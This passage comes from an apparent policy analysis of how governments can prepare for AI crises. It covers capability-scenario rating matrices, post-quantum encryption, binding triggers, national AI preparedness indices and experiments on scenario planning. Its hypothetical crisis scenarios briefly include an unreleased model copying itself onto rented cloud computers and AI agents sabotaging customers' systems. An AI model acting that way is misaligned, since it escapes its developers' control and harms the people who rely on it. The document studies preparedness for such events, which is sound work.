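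The axes guard against the bias in the American list. A team that just collected frightening stories about cyberattacks would probably have many about hostile states and few about accidents, whereas the grid requires it to look for both. But the grid covers only the dimensions the team thought to include. For example, none of the axes for cyberattacks distinguishes a crisis that unfolds in an hour from one that takes a month.

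Each capability pairs a function with a target. "Contain × deployment", for instance, means being able to cut off an AI system that is already in use. The format excludes vague entries such as "resilience to AI", which names neither an action nor the thing it acts on. Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 such pairs but did not claim that the list is complete.

Raters then judge each capability in each scenario on five criteria.

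| Symbol | Criterion | Scale | What the rater judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | Applicable | Yes or no | Does the scenario create a need for the capability? |
| *D* | Deployable | Yes or no | Could a competent government improvise it in time? |
| *N* | Necessary | Yes or no | Would the response fail without it, because nothing could replace it? |
| *E* | Effectiveness | 1 to 3 | From no noticeable effect to a change in the course of the crisis |
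| *X* | Side effects | 1 to 3 | From cost to the government alone to severe harm to others |

The yes-or-no criteria are *gates*, so a capability that fails one cannot make up for it with a high score elsewhere, as it could if the raters added up points. The scales are coarse because a small group of raters can put capabilities in a rough order more reliably than it can score them out of 100.

Timing can change every rating. For example, an unreleased model might copy itself from its developer's machines to computers rented from a cloud company. The raters divide the crisis into moments and ask at each one whether the government needs the capability yet, whether a well-meaning government would know that it should act, and whether the action could still reach its target. They rate effectiveness and side effects at the earliest moment when all three answers are yes. To judge whether the government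 could improvise, they look at the last moment before waiting would make the response weaker or more harmful. The raters soon face practical questions, such as who would notice the copy and whether any agency could legally order the cloud company to shut it down.

### How the decision rule changes the ranking

The completed matrix does not produce a ranking until the government decides what it wants from its capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues express each possible aim as a rule and calculate the share of scenarios in which a capability satisfies it. If there are *n* scenarios, two of the rules are:

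No-regret score = |{*s* : *A* = 1 and *E* ≥ 2 and *X* ≤ 2}| / *n*

Decisive-only score = |{*s* : *E* = 3 and *X* ≤ 2}| / *n*

The vertical bars mean the number of scenarios *s* that meet the condition between them. Both rules count only scenarios in which a capability has no severe side effects. The no-regret rule counts those in which the capability is needed and helps at least partly, while the decisive-only rule counts those in which it changes the course of the crisis.

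Suppose a government can fund only one of two capabilities. The first is a body that coordinates ministries, companies and allies. The second is a legal power to halt the deployment of an AI system, with staff to enforce it. The government tests both in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Coordinating body | Power to halt deployment |
|---|---|---|
| One company's AI agents sabotage its customers' systems | *E* = 2, *X* = 1 | *E* = 3, *X* = 2 |
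| A faulty update makes a popular agent delete records | *E* = 2, *X* = 1 | *E* = 3, *X* = 2 |
| Criminals run a stolen model on their own machines | *E* = 2, *X* = 1 | *E* = 1, *X* = 2 |
| A virus designed with AI is already spreading | *E* = 2, *X* = 1 | Not applicable |
| **No-regret score** | 4/4 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| **Decisive-only score** | 0/4 = 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

The no-regret rule ranks the coordinating body first, while the decisive-only rule ranks the power to halt deployment first. Better forecasts would not settle the choice, because even if the government gave more weight to the scenarios it thought most likely, the body would still score 1 under the no-regret rule and 0 under the decisive-only rule. The choice depends on whether officials value modest help in every crisis more than stopping some crises outright.

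The right choice depends partly on what the government already has. A new crisis committee would add little in a country that already has several but has no legal way to switch anything off. It might help a lot if strong powers are scattered among six ministries.

The name "no-regret" overstates what the rule guarantees. Choosing the coordinating body still leads to considerable regret, in the decision-theoretic sense, in the first two scenarios, because the power to halt deployment would have done much better there. Neither rule accounts for cost. A capability that helps in every scenario may still be a bad purchase if it costs ten times as much as one that helps in most of them.

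Side effects can also make one capability's score depend on another capability. If hospitals relied on the popular agent in the second scenario, halting it might do severe harm, so *X* would rise to 3 and the power's score would fall to 0.25 under both rules. Giving the hospitals a way to work without the agent would bring the score back to 0.5. A planner who looked at each row of the matrix separately could easily overlook this benefit of the backup.

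### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on 13 of the 65 capabilities. Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions at home and acting jointly with other countries, led the ranking under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Under that rule, containing a deployed system rose to the highest score, 0.32 (nine of 28 scenarios), and mobilising institutions fell to 0.04 (one scenario).

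The raters also thought governments could improvise very little, judging that all but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation. The gap between what a crisis would demand and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological threats (38 per cent) and cyberattacks (36 per cent), where existing institutions could do part of the work. In the most demanding loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute.

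That last result weakens the case for buying the most widely useful capability first. If a response needs 12 capabilities and fails when one is missing, a government that has bought only the most widely useful one has little protection against loss of control. It would do better to compare whole packages than single capabilities.

The pilot is too small to establish which capabilities governments should acquire, and Mengesha and colleagues do not claim that it does. They rated only a fifth of the capabilities and gave each of those at most two ratings. They also designed the method, collected the scenarios and did the rating themselves. Many ratings concern powers that no state has ever used, so the raters had to guess how well those would work. Changing one rating can move a score by 1/28, or about 0.04, which is the entire decisive-only score for mobilising institutions.

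They suggest that a government could act before settling its attitude to risk, because most rules produced similar rankings. The rankings are similar partly because four of the five rules count partial effects, subject to a condition about side effects, substitutes or severity. A capability that helps a little in almost every scenario therefore has an advantage under all four. The fifth rule, which requires a major effect, produced a different ranking.

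A rating convention may also have favoured coordination. When raters judged a capability, they assumed that any other capabilities it hands over to were already in place. They would therefore judge a coordinating office as if the teams it would call on existed, even in a country that had none.

Giving every scenario equal weight is not neutral either, because the result then depends on which scenarios are in the library. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the most severe one. Only 14 per cent of the library's scenarios fit Slow Burn, the British scenario for 2030 in which AI progress slows. A government that expected slow progress could reasonably ask for a milder library.

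A larger trial should use raters from outside the team, have some of them rate the same cases, and report how often they agree. The full matrix has 65 × 28 = 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario. Each pair needs up to five judgements, so a single rater would make up to 9,100. Mengesha and colleagues tried using language models as additional raters, which would save time, but they say anyone doing this must first check the models against human experts. Even a complete matrix would show only what the crises demand, so a separate audit would have to establish what a particular country can do.

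Two of their recommendations are cheap and do not depend much on the ratings. A government can decide now which institution leads in each kind of AI crisis and check whether that institution has working contacts with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the coronavirus pandemic, when they already needed them.

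### Post-quantum encryption as a robust option

Some robust options are already in use, such as repairing flaws in government software, which helps whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent. Narayan told Parliament that British officials had used AI in two pilot programmes to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments. The figure does not show how many flaws remain.

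Encryption offers a clearer test, because it now faces a danger its designers did not plan for. Computers use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys over the internet and to check digital signatures. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a practical amount of time. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind many older systems, so NIST, the American standards agency, issued *post-quantum* standards based on different mathematics.

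In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that each company, working on its own with AI models it had not yet released, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. NIST's post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses. An organisation that had switched to those standards because it feared quantum computers was therefore also protected against these weaknesses, even if it had never considered that AI might find them.

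Timing was the harder part. Both companies had planned to complete their own switch several years from now but have brought it forward to the first half of 2027. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US government had already moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster change and said they were helping others to make it. A robust option such as post-quantum encryption protects only those who have adopted it, and most of the work of replacing old encryption remains to be done.

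New discoveries could still weaken the new standards. Anthropic separately described a quantum attack on structured lattices, the type of mathematics behind two of the main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, so the attack is far from practical. But it shows that enlarging such systems in a certain way would increase their security more slowly than experts had believed. CIRG expects the attack to improve, though it does not know whether an improved version could threaten the standards. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that AI had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme also designed to resist quantum computers.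 A system designed to withstand one danger may therefore not withstand another, even if it is labeled "post-quantum".

CIRG still recommends continuing the switch, since much smaller quantum computers could break the older systems. It also encourages hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme has a 10 per cent chance of failing during its working life, and the failures are independent, a hybrid has a 1 per cent chance of failing. If a single discovery would break both, the chance is still 10 per cent, so CIRG calls for schemes with different mathematical foundations.

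The most robust capability here is *crypto-agility*, the ability to replace encryption quickly. It would help if a quantum computer arrived, if AI broke an older system, or if AI broke one of the new standards. An agency first has to find out where it uses encryption, which equipment it cannot update, and who can make the change without interrupting services. It also needs replacements to switch to, and CIRG wants NIST to approve more systems with different designs, even if they are less efficient. Crypto-agility closely fits Collingridge's advice to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can correct.

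### Signposts and binding triggers

Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave open when a government should buy each capability. Planners handle such timing with *signposts*, which are observable indicators they choose in advance and use to decide when to review or change a plan. A *trigger* specifies the value an indicator must reach and the action that follows.

The right signpost depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues want security policy to follow AI's capabilities and labour policy to follow its observed effects. They add that officials should judge a capability by whether it changes an existing risk, for example by giving attackers an advantage over defenders in cybersecurity. Investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about AGI.

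A security trigger should come well before the danger it guards against. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every *d* months, a response takes *L* months to build, and the danger begins at length *T*, the trigger should be no higher than *T*/2^(*L*/*d*). Suppose, for illustration, that a government expects AI that can complete 170-hour software tasks (about a working month) to overwhelm its cyberdefences, which would take a year to strengthen. If it waited for AI to reach that level before responding, it would start a year late, however fast AI was improving. With a doubling time of seven months, the trigger should be about 52 hours. With a doubling time of three months, the recent pace quoted in the British scenarios, it should be about 11 hours, which leading models had already passed by February 2026.

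No single indicator is reliable enough to depend on alone. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years, and that test questions leak into training data. They recommend combining several imperfect signals. Suppose a government tracks five independent indicators, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year. The chance of responding to a false alarm that year is about 23 per cent if one indicator is enough to trigger the response, but about 2 per cent if two are required. If each indicator has a 70 per cent chance of detecting a real change, at least two will detect it about 97 per cent of the time. The benefit would be much smaller if all five relied on the same few benchmarks.

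The most important indicator of rapid progress is the share of AI companies' research that AI does, but a company that published its share could help its rivals or attract regulation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies agree on a common way to measure it, perhaps with the government's help. A law requiring companies to report the figure confidentially would be more dependable, since each would know that its competitors had to report too.

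Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because a forecast does not show them what difference their decisions would make. Similarly, ministers could easily see a good signpost and still do nothing if nobody has tied it to an action.

Binding triggers would reduce that risk. The government would decide in advance who must act when AI crosses a given threshold, and with what powers and money. It would make this decision before anyone knew which company or ministry would bear the cost. Without such a rule, people who stand to lose from action can delay it by arguing about whether AI has crossed the threshold.

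In "if-then commitments," AI developers promise to apply certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous capability. But a developer can rewrite its promise. Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic now makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. Published thresholds also differ between companies, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Governments have begun to require reports of serious incidents, in the European Union since August 2026 and in California since January. Such laws supply a signpost, but it is useful only if the agency receiving a report can act on it.

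The main argument against binding triggers is that they may fix the wrong measure in law, as happened with the American limits on computer exports. Automatic action on a false alarm could also do serious damage, for example by disconnecting systems that hospitals need. A government could limit both problems by making only cheap and reversible steps automatic. When two indicators passed their thresholds, a response team would receive money and staff, and developers would have to give government testers access within a week. A minister would still have to approve a shutdown, but would have to publish a decision within a few days and justify it, even if the decision was not to act. The law could require officials to review each threshold every six months and let any unreviewed threshold lapse.

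A fixed rule can be as simple as a date. Otto reports that in encryption, new purchases for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Officials set that date before they issued their warning in December, so agencies and their suppliers already had a deadline to work towards.

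## National preparedness indices

A government that knows what an AI crisis would demand also needs to know what its country already has. Composite indices offer a quick answer by combining dozens of statistics about skills, infrastructure, laws and institutions into one score per country, which makes countries easy to compare. Several now cover AI. No AI shock has yet been large enough to test them, and the best evidence on how far to trust such scores comes from an index of pandemic preparedness published a few months before COVID-19.

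### How a composite index works

Preparedness can't be measured directly, so indices use measurable indicators as proxies. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* scores 174 countries using about 30 indicators in four groups: digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic openness, and regulation and ethics. Some indicators are hard statistics, such as the number of broadband subscriptions, while others are opinions, such as survey answers about how well the law adapts to digital business.

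The indicators come in different units, so the builder has to put them on a common scale. The IMF uses this formula for each one:

Scaled score = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The worst country gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose the worst country has 20 secure internet servers per 1,000 people, the best has 100, and a third has 60. The third country scores 0.5. If the best country then expands to 180, the third country's score falls to 0.25, although nothing there has changed. A country that scores 1 could still be badly prepared, because the score means only that no other country did better.

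Next, the builder decides how much each indicator counts. The IMF takes the simple average of the indicators in each group, and then of the four groups. This seemingly neutral method gives an indicator in a small group more weight than one in a large group. Digital infrastructure has ten indicators, so each contributes 2.5 per cent of the total. Regulation and ethics has two or three, depending on how one counts them, so the survey question about digital business law contributes at least 8 per cent.

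The IMF also tried principal component analysis, which derives the weights from how the indicators vary together, and got equivalent results, so the scores are not an artifact of the weighting. But both versions use the same indicators, so neither can show a shortage of anything the index leaves out.

### What an average hides

A country that scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 on four dimensions has an average of 70, the same as a country that scores 70 on all four. If the 10 is for emergency response, the first country may be in much more danger. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, is about 52 for the first country and 70 for the second.

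The choice of mean affects how much a government can raise its overall score by improving in one area. If a country scores 90 in three areas and 10 in a fourth, raising one of the 90s to 100 adds 2.5 points to the ordinary average, and so does raising the 10 to 20. With the geometric mean, the first improvement adds about 1.4 points and the second almost 10.

A single zero reduces a geometric mean to zero. The IMF's scaling gives a zero to the worst country on each indicator, so an index that used a geometric mean would have to start the scale above zero. Raters judged that in the worst loss-of-control scenarios, a country's response would fail if any one part were missing. In those scenarios, the score of 10 would matter more than either average, and even 52 may overstate the country's preparedness.

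Countries have uneven preparedness profiles. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) score 195 countries on six "pillars" in the latest Government AI Readiness Index, published by the consultancy Oxford Insights. The Netherlands ranks 4th overall and Kenya 68th, yet Kenya scores higher for resilience, 70.7 against 66.6. The United Arab Emirates ranks 19th, with 97 for public sector adoption but 43 for resilience. Denmark has the highest resilience score, 90, but ranks 11th overall, while the United States ranks first overall but ninth on resilience. Some pillars evidently count for more than others in the overall score, since Brazil's six scores average 73.5 but its published total is 69.6.

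### Readiness to adopt AI

The IMF and Oxford Insights publish the two broadest AI indices. In the table below, the IMF's top scores and China's position come from NDTV's *International Monetary Fund maps 174 countries artificial intelligence readiness*.

| | IMF AI Preparedness Index | Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How prepared is the economy to adopt AI? | How far can the government harness AI to benefit the public? |
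| Date of the data or edition | 2023 | 2025, corrected in January 2026 |
| Parts | Digital infrastructure; human capital and labour policy; innovation and economic integration; regulation and ethics | Policy capacity; governance; AI infrastructure; public sector adoption; development and diffusion; resilience |
| Leading countries | Singapore (0.80), Denmark (0.78), United States (0.77) | United States (88.4), France (80.8), United Kingdom (77.8) |
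| China | 31st | 8th |

*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) separates readiness, the capacity to adopt AI, from preparedness, the capacity to adapt to its effects. Under these definitions, the Oxford index measures readiness, while the IMF's measures preparedness because it includes social protection and retraining.

The IMF's notes describe the focus of its index as preparedness for adoption, and the weights support that description. Social protection and programmes such as retraining are two of eleven indicators in their group, and together make up about 4.5 per cent of the total, less than the 5 per cent given to fixed telephone lines and postal reliability. The IMF counts the post because reliable delivery takes good logistics and skilled staff, but a planner worried about mass unemployment would be unlikely to choose these weights. The index also rewards countries where individual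 firms set wages, because flexible pay may speed adoption, though the IMF concedes that centralised bargaining could do more to retrain workers and protect their rights.

Earlier editions of Oxford Insights' index measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The new edition also covers how governments limit AI's harms and manage the transition, mostly under its resilience pillar, which includes social, economic and environmental challenges and new security threats. The other five pillars mainly concern policy, rules, computing power and the use of AI.

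The policy pillar seems to reward formal plans. Egypt and Serbia score 100 on it, while Switzerland scores 39. Jamaica rose from 122nd to 99th in the year it published an AI strategy, though the index's new method may also have helped. Levy Yeyati warns that governments may "invest for the index" by writing strategies and opening showcase institutions, and so neglect more useful capabilities.

Levy Yeyati found an average correlation of only 0.33 among seven AI indices. India's rank varied by 61 places across them, and that of the United States by four. Some pairs agreed much more closely. The two indices in the table agreed most, with a correlation of 0.93, measured before Oxford Insights changed its question. If two indices supposedly measure different things but rank countries almost identically, both may reflect some general strength, such as wealth or competent administration. The IMF's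 scores rise steeply with income. In *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready*, Vota (2026) reports averages of 0.68 in advanced economies, 0.46 in emerging markets and 0.32 in low-income countries.

Small differences in rank mean little. Oxford Insights first published its 2025 results in December with errors in the data. Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank, reported the United Kingdom in second place and France in third, but the correction reversed them. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported that the country had risen to 49th. The corrected position is 43rd, a change of six places, almost as large as the reported rise over the year. The IMF advises against using its own index to rank countries. The index's data are also ageing, though the BIS, the international bank for central banks, still used the 2023 figures in 2026.

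*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) applies the same approach to the possibility, which experts dispute, that AI systems could become able to feel pleasure or suffering. It scores 31 jurisdictions against written criteria instead of against one another, so a jurisdiction can rank first with a low score, as the United Kingdom does with 49 out of 100. Language models produced the initial scores, which people then reviewed. The Netherlands' score varied between 30 and 50 across repeated runs. Replacing the ordinary average with a geometric mean changed the ranking little, although Italy, which had very uneven scores, fell five places.

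### Measuring the capacity to withstand AI

Milan Gandhi and colleagues designed the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* to assess how well a society would withstand a particular AI risk. They adapted methods from research on disaster resilience and sorted the indicators into three groups also used in climate research. *Vulnerability* covers background conditions, such as poverty or heavy reliance on digital services. *Coping capacity* covers the means to respond and recover immediately after a shock. *Adaptive capacity* covers policies that reduce the danger over years, including those that change how the system works.

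The framework has prototype indicators for two risks, AI-assisted cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks. Its only trial on a real country used public data on Australia. These are some of the entries for cyberattacks:

| Part | What the indicators cover | Australian data |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | 97.1% of people use the internet; 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees had been attacked, against an OECD average of 19.5% |
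| Coping capacity | Incident response; number of specialists; how quickly users install security updates | A national centre responds around the clock; 1.8 million developers use the code-sharing site GitHub, the 19th-highest number in the world |
| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards; AI-assisted defence | 70% of businesses report taking preventive measures; 15% of government entities met the required practices in 2024 |

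Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate a score for Australia. They had no definition of adequate resilience and no matching data for other countries, so they could not say whether any of these figures was good enough. Many of their sources were rankings, which could show that Australia was ahead of others but not that it was safe.

One comparison in the trial supports looking at the separate indicators. The International Telecommunication Union places Australia in the top tier of its Global Cybersecurity Index, labelled "role-modelling", but in the same year 85 per cent of Australian government entities fell short of the cybersecurity practices required of them. This shortfall would not have appeared in a framework that used only the index result.

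Other indicators are harder to interpret. A high share of attacked businesses may mean a country is an easy target, or its businesses are good at noticing attacks. The number of GitHub users is a poor measure of security specialists, because most software developers are not security experts. The prototype also has no indicator for dependence on a few foreign suppliers, although Gandhi and colleagues describe the harm this can cause. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American firm CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police, and losses exceeded A$1 billion.

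The prototype leaves out loss of control over AI because Gandhi and colleagues thought the definitions were too undeveloped to support an assessment. They present the framework as a preliminary input to planning. Much of their information on biological risks comes from the Global Health Security Index, which ranks Australia fifth for its health system and second for disease surveillance. Researchers have compared that index with what happened in a real emergency.

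### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their compliance with international norms and their wider exposure to risk. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. Within months, countries around the world faced the COVID-19 pandemic, the kind of emergency the index covered.

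Early tests of the Global Health Security index gave poor results. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) found a weak correlation of 0.31 between the index's scores and deaths per million up to July 2020. The correlation was also in the wrong direction, since countries with better scores tended to report more deaths. The Joint External Evaluation, a separate assessment of health security, did no better, with a correlation of 0.37. The two assessments had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, so close agreement between indices does not show that either predicts outcomes. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) reports that most published tests were unfavourable to the index, many because higher scores were associated with higher mortality.

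The relationship between index scores and pandemic deaths also depended on when it was measured. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) studied the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per head (a correlation of 0.52). The relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed to −0.55, with higher scores going with fewer deaths. A small group of European countries can't show whether the index predicts outcomes worldwide, but judging it on the first wave alone would have been premature.

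*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in the *Lancet* in 2022, covered 177 countries up to September 2021. It found no link between the index and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died, after standardising both to make countries comparable. Health-care capacity did not help explain the differences either, but trust did. The model implies 12.9 per cent fewer infections worldwide if every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, which is at the 75th percentile. For trust between people, the figure is 40.3 per cent, with a range of 24 to 51 per cent. Both estimates assume that trust caused the difference, which a comparison of countries cannot establish.

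Other research on trust has mixed findings. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2024) found lower mortality where people trusted one another more. *Covid-19*, a 2023 review, describes a cross-country study in which infections peaked early both where trust was low and where it was high. People who trust one another follow advice but also mix more freely.

Much of the case against the index rested on officially reported deaths, which make well-prepared countries look worse because they tend to record a larger share of their deaths. Suppose COVID-19 kills 100 in every 100,000 people in a country that records 90 per cent of these deaths, and 150 in every 100,000 in a country that records 40 per cent. The official rates would be 90 and 60, so the country with the lower true death rate would look worse. Age also skews the comparison, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous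 to old people and many high-scoring countries have older populations.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrected for both problems and controlled for national income. It compared countries 300 days after each one's first reported case.

| Death rate used | Change in deaths for each 10% increase in the index |
|---|---|
| As reported | 3% higher, consistent with no link |
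| Corrected for missing deaths | 7% lower, consistent with no link |
| Corrected for missing deaths and age | About 10% lower |

The uncertainty around the last figure runs from no effect to about 20 per cent fewer deaths. At 100 days the link was stronger, with deaths about 16 per cent lower.

Correcting for unreported deaths is justified. The index gives countries credit for detecting disease, but countries that detect more disease also report more of their deaths, so a test based on reported deaths counts that ability against them. However, researchers have to estimate the missing deaths, and the estimates are least certain where records are worst.

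Differences in timing may also help reconcile the *Lancet* result with the later one. The advantage of a high score was greatest in the first 100 days, while the *Lancet* analysis covered 21 months. Preparedness may have helped countries early on and then mattered less than whether people kept cooperating. Neither study tested that explanation directly. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines excess deaths, which include deaths not recorded as COVID-19, and describes the large differences between countries as still not fully explained.

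### What the pandemic implies for AI indices

AI indices have less evidence to build on than the health index did. The people who built the health index could study earlier epidemics, and researchers could test it against infections and deaths. Even so, their studies reached conflicting results, and the link that emerged after correcting for unreported deaths and age was modest. An AI index has to measure preparedness for effects on jobs, security and public services at once, with few past cases to learn from and no agreed outcome to predict, so a high score today, however precise, is a guess about what will matter.

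The first tests of AI indices will probably have the same reporting problem. A country with a law on AI incidents and a competent agency will record more incidents than one with neither. If researchers simply compare index scores with incident counts, the countries that monitor incidents most closely will look the least prepared.

Differences in exposure will also distort comparisons between countries, as differences in age did in the pandemic. A country that scores well on readiness to adopt AI will tend to hand more work to AI systems, and sooner, so it will face job losses and system failures before its neighbours do. A fair test would compare countries with similar levels of AI use. This adjustment matters even more than the one for age did, because the conditions that lead to heavy AI use also raise a country's score on the IMF index. The index could be right about adoption and top-ranked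 countries could still suffer the most disruption, in which case their ministers would have been wrong to read a high rank as protection.

Neither the IMF's list of indicators nor the prototype for cyberattacks includes a direct measure of trust. Adding one from existing surveys would be easy. Its weight should depend on the risk, because trust matters more when millions of people have to act together (for example, by ignoring a faked announcement that their bank has failed) than when a few engineers can contain a fault.

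Researchers can test parts of a preparedness index without waiting for a catastrophe. The CrowdStrike update reached many countries on the same day, so they could compare how long each country's banks and airports took to recover with its previously published score, allowing for how many organisations used the software. The next large outage would make a better test if each index's publishers said in advance which countries should recover fastest and how they would correct for differences in exposure and reporting. A good result would support only the parts of an index that deal with technical failures. Labour-market indicators would need a separate test, such as how quickly displaced workers found new jobs after similar firms in several countries automated the same work.

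For now, the separate indicators are more useful to a government than the total. A minister who learns that 15 per cent of Australian government entities met the required security practices knows which offices to start with, and can check next year's figure for improvement.

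## Experiments and field studies on whether foresight works

Governments that pay for foresight expect it to improve their decisions, but researchers have seldom checked whether it does. By 1981, 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000, a list of America's largest companies, reported using scenarios. More than thirty years later, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three experiments on whether scenarios influence managers' judgement, all with students. That study and several later experiments have filled part of the gap, and a few studies have followed companies or governments over several years.

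### Scenarios and overconfidence

People who predict a number are usually too sure of it. In most tests, people's 90 per cent confidence ranges contain the right answer much less than 90 per cent of the time. A company that plans with ranges that are too narrow prepares for too few outcomes, and consultants recommend scenarios as a remedy.

In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), Schoemaker tested whether working through scenarios widens the ranges people give for uncertain quantities. MBA students chose a business question that mattered to them, such as a firm's future profit margin or market share. They gave a best estimate and a 90 per cent range, worked through a scenario exercise, and then gave a new range, which was wider. But the experiment had no control group, and some students may have widened their ranges just because they had to answer twice.

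According to Phadnis and colleagues, Kuhn and Sniezek got the opposite result in 1996. Psychology undergraduates made forecasts for the next five decades on subjects such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues think the difference in results may have come from the control group or from the students' familiarity with the questions. Few psychology students know much about long-run murder rates, so a scenario may have given them their first reason to believe a particular number.

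A scenario also has to be believable to have the intended effect. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* reports another of Schoemaker's findings, that ranges can shrink when people have to give reasons for extreme outcomes, because they find the reasons hard to believe. A badly argued scenario about superintelligence in 2029 could make a sceptical official more certain that it won't happen.

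Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, report that neither their own experiment nor the work by Phadnis and colleagues reproduced the original result. Phadnis and colleagues used a different kind of exercise, so the effect may still exist under conditions that nobody has identified. But there is little evidence that scenarios reliably correct overconfidence.

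The wording of a scenario exercise may matter more than the story. Scenario guides usually ask participants for two outcomes that are extreme but still plausible. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) gave 264 graduates a diagram of the forces affecting British house prices and the current median price, £264,244, then asked each for a high and a low figure for a year later. Some had to give "surprising" figures, others "plausible" or "probable" ones.

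The gap between the high and low figures averaged about £193,000 for "surprising", £91,000 for "plausible" and £76,000 for "probable". The same participants also estimated monthly deaths from COVID-19. "Surprising" again produced the widest range, while the ranges for "plausible" and "probable" were not significantly different.

People who give a more extreme number when asked for a "surprising" one are partly just following instructions, and the experiment did not show that the wider ranges were more accurate. But it does suggest that workshop participants who are asked for plausible extremes will mostly describe probable ones. A team that wants to find out where a plan would fail should ask directly for surprising outcomes.

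### Why details make a future seem likelier

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for scoring experts' political predictions over many years, found that working through scenarios made experts' forecasts less accurate. Econlib (2006) summarises the experiments, which used scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. Before the exercise, the probabilities experts gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent, as they must when exactly one outcome will occur. Afterwards, the total for Canada averaged 158 per cent. Accuracy fell because the experts had raised their probabilities for events that never happened.

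The exercise misled open-minded subject experts the most. Tetlock calls people who draw on many ideas "foxes" and people who explain everything with one theory "hedgehogs". Foxes normally forecast better, but hedgehogs did better in this exercise because they dismissed the odder stories.

Part of the explanation is that a general question, such as "Will Canada break up?", gives people little to picture. A scenario describes a specific route, such as one in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario and Alberta considers joining the United States. Picturing a route brings to mind reasons why it could happen, so people raise its probability. But they forget to take the same amount away from the futures they are not picturing.

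Details can also make a scenario easier to believe by supplying a cause. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that a suspension would follow. The typical estimate for the longer story, in which the invasion gave a reason for the suspension, was more than three times as high. This would be impossible if both groups held the same consistent beliefs, because an added event can never make a story more likely. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

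Dividing every probability by 1.58 would bring the Canadian total back to 100 per cent and reduce a 40 per cent estimate to about 25 per cent. But it would correct the individual estimates only if the exercise had inflated them all in the same proportion. If the group spent a morning on secession and five minutes on the status quo, secession would still have too large a share after the correction.

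Schoemaker's favourable result and Tetlock's unfavourable one may come from the same bias. Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias to counteract another, since the details that make an extreme outcome seem too likely also lead overconfident people to take it seriously. The failed replications weaken this account, but it suggests who might benefit. A manager whose 90 per cent ranges contain the right answer only half the time would do better with wider ones. An expert whose ranges are already the right width would only become vaguer, which is roughly what happened to Tetlock's foxes.

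Training can apparently prevent the worst of the error. In the first year of a forecasting competition sponsored by American intelligence, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*) randomly assigned nearly 1,600 forecasters to no training, scenario training or probability training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to generate more possible futures and use decision trees, but also warned them against incoherent stories and probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. The probability course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

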